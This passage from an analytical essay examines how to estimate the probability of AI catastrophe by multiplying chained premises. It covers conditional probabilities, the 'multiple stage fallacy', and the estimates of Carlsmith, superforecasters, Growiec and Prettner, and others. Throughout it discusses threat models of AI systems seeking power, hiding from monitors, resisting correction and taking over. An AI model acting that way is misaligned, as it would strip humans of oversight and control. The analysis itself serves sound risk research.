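The same arithmetic applies to safety measures. Developers often use several so that one can work if the others fail, which means a disaster requires all of them to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that using several measures provides no extra protection if they all fail under exactly the same conditions. Bhardwaj and colleagues found something close to this in an experiment with 18,000 tasks, in each of which one AI agent handed its work to another. When the two agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90 per cent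 of the tasks where at least one failed. If each copy fails on 39 per cent of tasks, roughly the measured rate, independent failures would coincide on about 15 per cent of tasks. With an overlap of 90 per cent, they coincide on about 37 per cent. This is strong evidence against assuming that copies of one model fail independently, but only indirect evidence about the five premises, some of which depend on institutions and the physical world as well as on AI.

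### What correct conditional probabilities already include

In the two-world example, multiplying the five premises' individual probabilities of 0.5 gives 3.1 per cent, but the true probability that all five hold is more than nine times as high. The chain rule requires the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones hold.

The correct figures are easy to find. The first premise has a probability of 0.5. If it is true, we are probably in the hard world, whose probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The second premise therefore has a conditional probability of (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. If that is true as well, the hard world is almost certain, and each of the remaining premises has a conditional probability of about 0.9. The full product is:

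0.5 × 0.82 × 0.890 × 0.899 × 0.900 ≈ 0.295

This is the same 29.5 per cent as before. Correct conditional probabilities already include the dependence between the premises, so raising the product again because they are correlated would count that dependence twice.

However, even a correctly calculated product gives only the probability that all five premises hold, and so leaves out every catastrophe that can happen when any of them is false. In the two-world example, the plain chain gives 29.5 per cent and the AND/OR structure gives 45.1 per cent. The missing 15.6 points come from futures in which, for instance, a system causes irreversible harm without resisting correction. More careful conditional probabilities would not recover those points, because the chain does not count those futures. So if the conditional probabilities are correct and the five premises together are enough for a catastrophe,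 the only structural error left is the omission of other routes. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about their own two-part formula, saying that nobody may drop the second part without explicitly assuming that its probability is zero.

In this example, ignoring the dependence and omitting the other routes together account for the difference between 3.1 and 45.1 per cent, but the share due to each error depends on which we correct first. If we correct for the dependence first, that adds 26.4 percentage points, and including the other routes adds 15.6. If we include the other routes first, they add 31.3 points, and correcting for the dependence adds 10.7.

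Nobody can be sure of having listed every route. Risk analysts sometimes allow for this with a "leak" term, the probability that the outcome happens in a way the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. If an unlisted route had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of the listed routes, an estimate of 3.1 per cent would rise to 1 − (0.95 × 0.96875), or 8.0 per cent, while an estimate of 34.4 per cent would rise only to 37.7 per cent. Omissions are therefore a greater concern for low estimates, since even an unlikely extra route could account for most of the risk.

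### A published formula with two routes

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a formula that combines "and" with "or". It concerns *transformative AI*, by which they mean AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. Their "doom" is human extinction or permanent human disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

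The four probabilities are conditional, each on the outcomes before it:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over, which means that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the probability that, if it takes over, its goals conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity.
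- p₄ is the probability that, if it takes over with good goals, it is not "corrigible".

Growiec and Prettner call an AI corrigible if it adjusts its goals as it learns more and keeps them from becoming corrupted as it improves itself. Correction-resistance concerns whether a system hinders people who try to change it, so it is not quite the opposite of corrigibility in their sense.

The first half of the formula covers an AI whose goals are bad from the start, and the second half covers one that starts with good goals but goes wrong later. For example, its industrial projects might release a pollutant whose dangers become apparent only after years, and the AI might then refuse to change course. The two halves can be added because the factor (1 − p₃) restricts the second to cases where the goals were good at the start, so they cannot both happen. Adding the three routes in the earlier example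 gave too high a figure because those routes overlap.

The formula can also be written as p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]. This form resembles the AND/OR structure, where affordances are outside the brackets and the alternatives are inside. Arrival and takeover are both necessary, but after that things can go wrong in two ways.

In the case that Growiec and Prettner call "radically agnostic", all four probabilities are 0.5:

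(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875, or about 19 per cent

Multiplying the probabilities of all four steps, as if every one were necessary, would give 6.25 per cent, a third of the correct answer. Counting only the first route would give 12.5 per cent.

Very different views can lead to almost the same total. In another of Growiec and Prettner's cases, transformative AI is certain to arrive, but p₂ and p₃ are each 0.3, and p₄ is 0.5. The first route contributes 0.09 and the second 0.105, for a total of 19.5 per cent. A person with these views doubts that AI will take over, whereas the agnostic has no firm opinion on any of the probabilities, and the two would probably want different precautions. Growiec and Prettner stress that the inputs are their own illustrations, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities.

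Growiec and Prettner's formula also omits some routes. They assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over, which excludes the one-act route, in which a system does fatal damage and people then switch it off. They acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the total risk must therefore be higher. They do include part of the human-failure route, because their definition of takeover covers cases where people voluntarily hand over decisions.

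The result also depends on what counts as doom. Growiec and Prettner expect any takeover to be irreversible, but they class the outcome as "cornucopia", a world of great abundance, if the AI has good goals and is corrigible. Some people would regard the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe even if the AI treated everyone well. For them, the probability of doom is p₁ × p₂, which is 25 per cent in the agnostic case and 30 per cent in the other.

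## Is multiplying the stages a fallacy?

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2 per cent. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, which Arbital's online article *Multiple stage fallacy* gives as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver thought Trump had at best an even chance at each stage, and 0.5⁶ is 0.0156, or about 2 per cent.

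By late March 2016, Trump had got through the first four stages. On Silver's figures, his chance of getting through the other two was 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Prices in prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied a chance of about 75 per cent, and Trump went on to win.

That alone doesn't refute the forecast, since things with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The 25 per cent is harder to defend, because it is the chance the August forecast implied for Trump once he reached the position he was in by March. Replacing the last two factors with the markets' 75 per cent changes the August forecast to 0.5⁴ × 0.75, or 4.7 per cent, which is three times the original figure but would still have made Trump a long shot. The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because by March traders knew not only that Trump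 had passed four stages but also how big his victories were and which rivals had given up.

*The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports Silver's explanation that his team had used no statistical model and had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. There was too little data for a model, because the present nomination process dates only from 1972. Silver had been revising his estimate for months, to about 5 per cent by September, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and to 12 or 13 per cent by early January. Trump had passed at most two stages by then, because Iowa and New Hampshire had not yet voted, so the original chain would have given him no more than 6.25 per cent.

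Sam Wang, who runs an election forecasting site at Princeton, was less forgiving in *Did data journalism lose* (Wang, 2016). He called the six stages an apparent case of motivated reasoning by people who disliked Trump, and complained that they had retreated from it slowly and grudgingly. If he is right, the stages served mainly to justify a low figure reached for other reasons.

### Five complaints under one name

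Yudkowsky uses Silver's forecast as his main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post that a colleague later republished on a forum. The name covers five complaints, and a chain of stages can be open to only some of them.

One mistake is to multiply the separate probabilities of the stages, when the chain rule requires the probability of each stage given all the earlier ones. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver judged Trump's chances of collecting delegates in the spring, he pictured Trump as he was in August, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won several states.

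Two more problems are about judgement. Even a forecaster who knows that the probabilities must be conditional may not adjust them enough. They can write "suppose Trump has passed the first four stages" without feeling the surprise of watching it happen, or asking what else would have to be true. People also tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent. In March 2016 the markets' figure implied something like 90 per cent for one of the remaining stages and 80 per cent for the other, and Yudkowsky points out how overconfident those numbers would have sounded without a market to back them up. But caution about each stage can produce a very confident conclusion, since a forecaster who gives 80 per cent to each of ten stages ends up almost 90 per cent sure that the event won't happen.

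Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. This is also a fault of judgement, or perhaps of honesty, but it lowers the product only when combined with the other mistakes, because extra stages can't change the product if every conditional probability is correct.

The remaining complaint is that forecasters often overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the stages they list are not necessary. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's forecast, but Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.

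### How splitting a stage lowers the answer

Suppose a couple think they have a 60 per cent chance of selling their flat by the summer. A friend points out that four things have to happen: somebody makes a decent offer, the survey turns up nothing serious, the buyer gets a mortgage, and the buyer doesn't have second thoughts. The couple decide that each of these is about 80 per cent likely if the earlier ones go well. The product is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent.

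Nothing about the flat has changed. To keep their estimate at 60 per cent, the couple would have had to give each step 88 per cent, and few people can tell 80 from 88 per cent when guessing. If the friend now splits every step in two and the couple give each of the eight parts 85 per cent, their estimated chance of a sale falls to 27 per cent.

However, this doesn't show that 60 per cent was right. The couple may have been thinking only about finding a buyer, in which case the friend has reminded them of real obstacles and 41 per cent is the better estimate. To find out, they could ask an estate agent how many similar flats sold within six months. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so it is much harder to tell whether listing more stages has corrected an estimate or distorted it.

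### In defence of stages

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying stages cannot be a fallacy in itself. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" could mean either that breaking an event into stages is a mistake, or only that people often make certain mistakes when they do it. Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether. One reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters there used stages all the time. That is only one person's memory, but it is some evidence that skilled people can use the method safely.

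Many outcomes depend on a long list of conditions, which a short argument may leave unstated. The claim that a power-seeking AI would take control, for example, involves several. Carlsmith stresses that getting and keeping power is much harder than seeking it. The system might have to hide from monitors in companies and governments, obtain a great deal of computing power, and wait for physical experiments that need laboratories and workers. Writing these down as stages makes them easier to examine. But Carlsmith also notes that a system could get computing power by hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing it, so a fair list has to include the alternatives as well as the obstacles.

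Yudkowsky's other target was the programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate he called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that people would freeze his body after death and a later civilisation would revive him. He had listed many things that could go wrong. His reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), points out that a footnote had stated that his probabilities were conditional. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going bankrupt assumed that society had not collapsed. He had left out alternative routes because he thought only one was likely enough to matter. He was also not a motivated sceptic, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

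Kaufman conceded that his first version had included too many categories of "other" problems, which together gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, and he had since corrected this. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a series of successes and fully account for what they imply about the later steps. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example of how much this can matter. Kaufman's estimates gave only about a 3 per cent chance that he would be safely frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and successful. Somebody would then be more likely to develop the technology for revival, and most of the later risks would shrink.

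Kaufman still defends the method, because thinking through the steps counteracts people's tendency to expect plans to go smoothly. He says businesses use it successfully to predict what share of website visitors will buy something. However, a business can observe thousands of visitors at every step and correct its figures, while a forecaster of AI catastrophe has no such feedback. The success of these sales estimates is therefore little evidence that the method works for forecasting AI catastrophe.

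Carlsmith attaches three caveats to his chain of premises about power-seeking AI. People may update too little when they suppose that the earlier premises are true. The answer may depend on how many premises the author lists. And his estimate is a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without satisfying every premise, so he warns against treating it as the total risk from AI.

### The same charge against arguments for doom

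An argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right also multiplies stages, but the small product is now the probability of survival. The forum essay *P(doom|AGI) is high*, for example, argues that somebody has to patch every exploit, loophole or unknown that could lead to catastrophe. If there are 24 of these and a reader generously gives each a 95 per cent chance of being dealt with, the chance of survival comes out at 29 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the reader would have to give each item about 99.6 per cent, which sounds reckless. Reluctance to state such extreme probabilities makes survival look unlikely here, just as it made Trump's nomination look unlikely.

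The items may also depend on one another. Programs that draw attractive pictures have to get hands, birds, shadows and colours right, and they exist partly because training that improves one of these tends to improve the rest. Similar reasoning, which treats each as a separate chance to fail, would wrongly imply that nobody could have built such a program.

Success at one safety problem doesn't always make success at the next more likely. A developer who has repaired twenty faults, each after it did some damage, has shown skill at repair but not at prevention. If the next fault can't be repaired afterwards, that record is not reassuring and may even be a bad sign. There would be more reason for hope if the developer had found most of the twenty before they did any harm.

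Arguments that list many routes to catastrophe can overstate the risk, which is the opposite of the error that multiplying a chain of stages can cause. Suppose there are twenty independent routes, each with a true probability of 1 per cent. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 18 per cent. If a worried forecaster estimates each route at 5 per cent, which still sounds modest, the total rises to 64 per cent. This mistake is hard to catch because writers who call the case for doom disjunctive seldom give a probability for each route.

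### A forecast with ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, offer an unusually explicit chain to test. They wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the probability of such AI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 per cent. The contest asked about AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give ten steps, each with a probability that is conditional on the ones before it:

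| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
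| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4 per cent. They admit that multiplying that many "is almost fated to produce low odds", so they ask whether they have overlooked parallel routes or used unconditional probabilities. They conclude that they have done neither.

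Their defence against the second error is good. They say that a world on its way to transformative AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world, so they give those steps higher probabilities than they otherwise would. They also think such a world would face a greater risk of war and regulation, because governments would feel threatened. Conditioning lowers the probability of avoiding them, so a critic can't assume that correcting for dependence always raises the product.

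The order of the steps is more of a problem. If the first five have all happened by 2043, then wars and depressions have evidently not prevented them, and there is little left to derail. Someone who reads the table strictly from top to bottom would therefore count the same risk twice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders notice this in a footnote and suggest that it may make more sense to estimate the growth of chip production on the assumption that nothing derails it. The multiplication is then valid, as long as the other early estimates make the same assumption.

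The last five steps multiply to 38 per cent, which implies a 62 per cent chance that something derails progress. A reader could check this by estimating the combined risk directly. If that estimate were only 30 per cent, the total would rise from 0.4 to about 0.7 per cent. The first three steps, which are technical, affect the total more. If a reader impressed by AI's rapid progress since 2023 treated both software steps as certain, the total would still be only 1.7 per cent. If the cost target were certain too, the total would be 10.4 per cent, the bottom of the judges' range.

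Nobody can score the forecast yet, because as of December 2026 its deadline is still sixteen years away. The charge of fallacy somewhat weakens one part of the argument, the claim that reaching even 10 per cent takes estimates that "feel unreasonably high". To reach 10 per cent, the steps would have to average 79 per cent, compared with about 58 per cent in the paper's table (both are geometric means). Whether 79 per cent is unreasonable depends on the evidence for each step, not on the number of steps. To refute the forecast itself, a critic would have to show, for example, that chips are likely to become cheap enough.

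Even if the forecast is right, the probability of catastrophe could be higher than the limit it sets. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that the cost of AI labour is irrelevant to a single devastating attack, since an AI would need to design the weapon only once. A catastrophe caused by such an attack therefore would not require all ten of their steps.

### A dispute over 2.6 per cent

The argument over a more recent estimate is directly about catastrophe. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* and listed five things that could prevent this. Each probability assumes that the earlier ones have failed. ("Aligning" an AI means giving it goals that are compatible with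 human interests.)

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 30% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 2.6 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog considers this an appallingly high risk, but it is far below the book's near-certainty. He anticipates the charge of fallacy and replies that his figures are explicitly conditional. In his view, Trump's early victories made the later ones very likely, whereas an AI that is misaligned and has given no warning is still not guaranteed to kill everyone.

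Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, answered in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but thinks this estimate has all the problems Yudkowsky described. He argues that calling a probability conditional doesn't ensure that its author has taken the condition into account.

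His best example is the third row. One reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for expecting more sophisticated methods to work is that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour and discourages other behaviour. But the third row applies only if such training has already failed in the second. A commenter objected that the second row was meant to cover all the standard methods, not only training on human ratings as Harms had assumed. Harms accepted the correction, but it makes the double counting worse, because if more methods have already failed in the second row, fewer are left for the third.

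Harms also suggests merging the two rows into a single stage with a 91 per cent chance of success. The product stays the same, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, but the claim becomes easier to judge. A reader who accepts 70 per cent for each row may doubt that there is a 91 per cent chance that somebody will align superintelligent AI in time. If that reader would put the chance at 80 per cent instead, the final estimate rises from 2.6 to 5.8 per cent.

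Harms is less convincing about the near miss. He divides it into five requirements: the AI must do something frightening, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then ban the technology more or less permanently. He notes that if each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about one in three, well below the 60 per cent in the table. He is deliberately using his opponent's method against him, but his calculation has the same weakness he complains about. If an AI has already done something terrifying, people are very likely to notice, so 80 per cent is too low for that step.

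The two also disagree about the historical evidence. Bentham's Bulldog says the Chernobyl disaster led people to shut down nuclear power, and Harms replies that many plants kept running and people are still building new ones. Carlsmith, whose position is between theirs, thinks nuclear accidents contributed to large cutbacks in some countries, including the United States, and that alarming AI failures could bring product recalls, new laws and international agreements. But he warns that such corrections might come too late if AI improves very quickly, or might not last if safer systems cost more or work less well.

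Harms's complaint that the estimate leaves out routes to catastrophe is only partly fair. He mentions human misuse, a gradual loss of influence, and a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage even though most others behave well. Bentham's Bulldog had limited the 2.6 per cent to misaligned AI and put the chance of AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 per cent. A gradual handover to systems that nobody intends to misuse doesn't fit easily under either figure.

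On another point, Harms seems clearly right. Applying general uncertainty to each stage makes the result depend on how the stages are chosen. Bentham's Bulldog argues that awareness of how uncertain everything is should make people doubt each step, and says that someone who gave every step 50 per cent would end up with about a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe. Harms shows that the same habit can produce the opposite result. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 gives it, like every other year, a 99 per cent chance of survival. The result is a 63 per cent chance that AI kills everyone.

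As an illustration, suppose that the more sophisticated methods have a 50 per cent chance of working once the ordinary ones have failed, that a near miss has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a shutdown, and that an AI which has got past every other obstacle has a 95 per cent chance of being able to defeat humanity. The estimate then rises from 2.6 per cent to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95, or 6.4 per cent. That is a serious correction, to about two and a half times the original, but it is still far from the certainty expressed in the book. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the second row, and neither the number of stages nor the way they combine can settle it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that existing models are friendly because training has made them so, while Harms thinks they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm.

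### When the charge succeeds

A critic who only counts the stages has not shown that anything is wrong. The charge succeeds against a particular chain when the critic can identify a mistake in it and show that correcting the mistake changes the answer by enough to matter. Three checks can bring such mistakes to light:

- Estimate a late stage on its own, and again on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. If the author uses the same figure in both cases, there should be a reason why the earlier stages make no difference.
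- Suppose that one stage is false and look for another way to reach the outcome. If there is one, estimate its probability and add whatever the chain has not already counted.
- Merge two neighbouring stages and estimate the result directly, preferably before looking at the separate figures. If the two answers are far apart, look for evidence that favours one of them, because either could be wrong.

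Suppose a sceptic gives each of the five premises from proxy gaming to catastrophe a probability of 50 per cent and multiplies them to get 3.1 per cent. If the third premise is that the system successfully resists correction, the chain fails the first check, because the third premise already implies the fifth. The fifth factor should then be 100 per cent, which doubles the answer to 6.25 per cent. The chain also fails the second check, because it omits the one-act route and the human-failure route, which raise the probability further. The charge of fallacy therefore succeeds against this chain.

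The charge of fallacy fails against a sceptic whose answer is low because they give AI systems only a 2 per cent chance of ever having large affordances. The total can't exceed 2 per cent, whatever is wrong with the rest of the chain, so the critic would have to argue about affordances.

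## What happens when people put numbers on the stages?

Yudkowsky's charge is partly psychological. He thinks people who estimate a chain stage by stage tend to get too low a figure. Since at least the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge compound events, and one of their best-known findings seems to suggest the opposite.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on several events combined. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

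- *Single event:* draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red. The chance is 50 per cent.
- *Chain:* draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 per cent are red, putting it back each time. The chance is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent.
- *Alternatives:* draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10 per cent are red, again putting each marble back. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent.

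Most people preferred the chain to the single event, and the single event to the alternatives, so they chose the worse bet both times. Each choice lowered their chance of winning by only two percentage points. But if they simply couldn't tell the difference, they would have split about evenly instead of favoring the worse bet.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by *anchoring*. People start from a number in front of them, here the 90 or 10 per cent, and don't move far enough from it. The same thing happened when they gave school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 512. Other students, who saw the numbers in descending order, started from larger products and gave a median of 2,250.

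If anchoring affects judgements about AI in the same way, people who judge the probability of catastrophe at a glance will overestimate it if they think of catastrophe as a chain, and underestimate it if they think any one of many routes would be enough. Tversky and Kahneman give everyday examples of both errors: people are too optimistic about plans, which need every step to succeed, and too relaxed about nuclear reactors, which can fail if any essential part does. So the direction of the bias depends on the structure, which is itself in dispute.

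All of this is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint, which is about the estimates for each stage. Bar-Hillel's gamblers could work out the chance of each draw from the mix of marbles, and the draws were independent, so they only had to combine the chances, which they did in their heads. A forecaster who multiplies on paper avoids that error but first has to estimate each stage. The same person's gut feeling could therefore be too high and their calculated product too low. When the two differ, we can't tell from the difference alone which is wrong.

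The premises about AI also differ from the marble task because they concern events that happen once and may cause one another. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones. Its results suggested that people use different strategies to judge conjunctions, so the size of the error with marbles is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

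### Missing branches and longer descriptions

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe in *Facts vs. Fears* how they tested what people do when a list of causes is incomplete. They showed some students a fault tree for a car that won't start, with six named branches, including the battery, the ignition and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other students saw a tree with only three of the named branches. All the students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch.

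Students with the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "other". One group with a shortened tree should have put 46.8 per cent there, because "other" now included the causes the researchers had removed, but the figure only doubled. In a repeat of the test with car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing causes.

Because the answers had to add up to 100, this doesn't show that people underestimated the total risk. A follow-up study did show this, because people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three explanations for the error and found that the main one was that people struggle to think of causes they haven't been shown. This is good evidence that a forecaster who writes down one chain to catastrophe and adds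 a small probability for "some other way" will make that probability too small.

However, a longer list can also inflate a probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler study the effect of *unpacking* an event, which means describing it in more detail. People think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" is more likely than a death from "natural causes", though the two descriptions cover the same deaths. To check whether people were treating the researchers' examples as a hint, Tversky and Koehler asked them to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent, which is impossible because each couple can be counted under only one digit.

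Conversely, people judge an event less likely when they read a more detailed description of how it might fail to happen. This supports part of Yudkowsky's claim, because a chain of conditions for catastrophe is also a list of ways to avoid one. Bentham's Bulldog presented his five stages as things that could save humanity. *Support Theory* implies that readers of such a list will tend to lower their estimates, while readers of a list of disaster scenarios will tend to raise theirs. Neither change shows that the readers have learned anything.

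The theory has needed some revision. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them should add up to 100 per cent. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which some totals were higher and some lower. So we can't safely work out people's estimate for survival by subtracting their estimate for catastrophe from 100 per cent.

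### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith published the best-known chain of probability estimates for AI catastrophe in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or political strategy, and that plan with a realistic understanding of what power would let them do. In 2023, the company Good Judgment asked its "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to assess the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each row of the table below assumes that the rows above it are true.

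| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
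| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith considered how the premises depend on one another. He says, for example, that the fourth premise becomes much more likely once the second and third are true, because people would then probably be building dangerous systems that they felt tempted to use. He gives the fifth premise only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the disempowerment of everyone.

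He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking but don't fit all six premises. For instance, somebody might build the system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. This addition is like the "all other problems" branch in the car study, so it may be too small. It also leaves out every catastrophe in which AI does not seek power, including the one-act route if the system causes the disaster by accident, and the human-failure route if people can't manage without AI.

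The estimate was never very stable. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the six premises, their product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. A geometric mean of 46 per cent per premise is enough to produce the low result, and 86 per cent produces the high one. His central estimate also moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

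Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, partly to see whether the number of stages was distorting the answer. He gave 65 per cent to the systems becoming feasible, 35 per cent to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20 per cent to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 per cent, close to the original figure. The individual stages differ between the two versions. For example, the last three premises of the longer one multiply to 25 per cent, while the last premise of the shorter one is 20 per cent.

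Even so, the agreement is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference. Carlsmith already knew the longer chain's result and was trying to make his figures consistent. He doubts that the exercise removed much bias, because he had become used to thinking in six premises. A better test would be to give one group the long chain and another the short chain, as in the car study, and compare their totals.

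Each of Carlsmith's percentages after the first assumes that the premises in the rows above it are true. Thorstad (2026), who criticises the case for AI catastrophe in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the six premises as unconditional claims. That suits his purpose, because he wants to show that some of the claims lack support and doesn't multiply anything. But Carlsmith's percentages don't fit the restated claims. For example, he gives disempowerment, the fifth premise, a 40 per cent chance *if* power-seeking AI has already done enormous damage, but his figures imply only about a 5.4 per cent chance that all of the first five premises come true. Estimating each unconditional claim separately and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because the chain rule requires each probability to be conditional on the earlier premises.

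Thorstad also argues that the leading arguments for the third and fourth premises both rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. If that idea is wrong, two of the six stages lose their main support together.

### What the superforecasters disagreed about

The superforecasters' figures for the first three steps multiply to 42 per cent, twice Carlsmith's result, but their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5 per cent, about a fiftieth of his. They thought it quite likely that people would have strong reasons to build powerful systems and would find it hard to make them safe. But they doubted that the damage would reach a trillion dollars, and if it did, they gave only a one in twenty chance that humanity would end up disempowered.

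The superforecasters also gave only a 40 per cent chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which someone might think could survive under AI rule. Readers who regard the permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself can leave out the last row. This raises the superforecasters' product from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent and barely changes Carlsmith's.

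The superforecasters also gave an overall probability of 1 per cent that all six premises would prove true, about five times the product of the group's figures. Combining a group's answers can produce such a gap even when each person's answers are consistent. Suppose Ann gives 90 per cent to each of two premises and Ben gives 10 per cent to each. The average for each premise is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent. But Ann's product is 81 per cent and Ben's is 1 per cent, so the average of their products is 41 per cent.

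The superforecasters' answers to separate questions in the same project imply an even higher figure. They gave a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by 2070. If it arrived by then, they put the chance of out-of-control AGI causing an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 per cent, which is twelve times the product of the six premises, but it covers an extra 130 years and doesn't require the catastrophe to pass through Carlsmith's stages. It also starts from a different event, since the group gave Carlsmith's first premise 80 per cent rather than 40. A fair test of the chain would have been to ask the same people for a direct estimate of the same outcome by the same date.

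Even a fair test might not settle which method to trust. Yudkowsky would expect the direct estimate to be higher than the product of the stages because people set the conditional probabilities too low. Anchoring would also make it higher, because people who judge a chain as a whole don't lower their estimate enough for the number of steps. As with the couple's flat, we could tell these explanations apart only with a record of past outcomes, and there is no such record for AI catastrophe.

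Carlsmith moved his view only a little towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to them on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. These are reasonable doubts about the 0.2 per cent figure, but they apply just as strongly to his own, since he has no record on such questions either.

### When the same people give high numbers throughout

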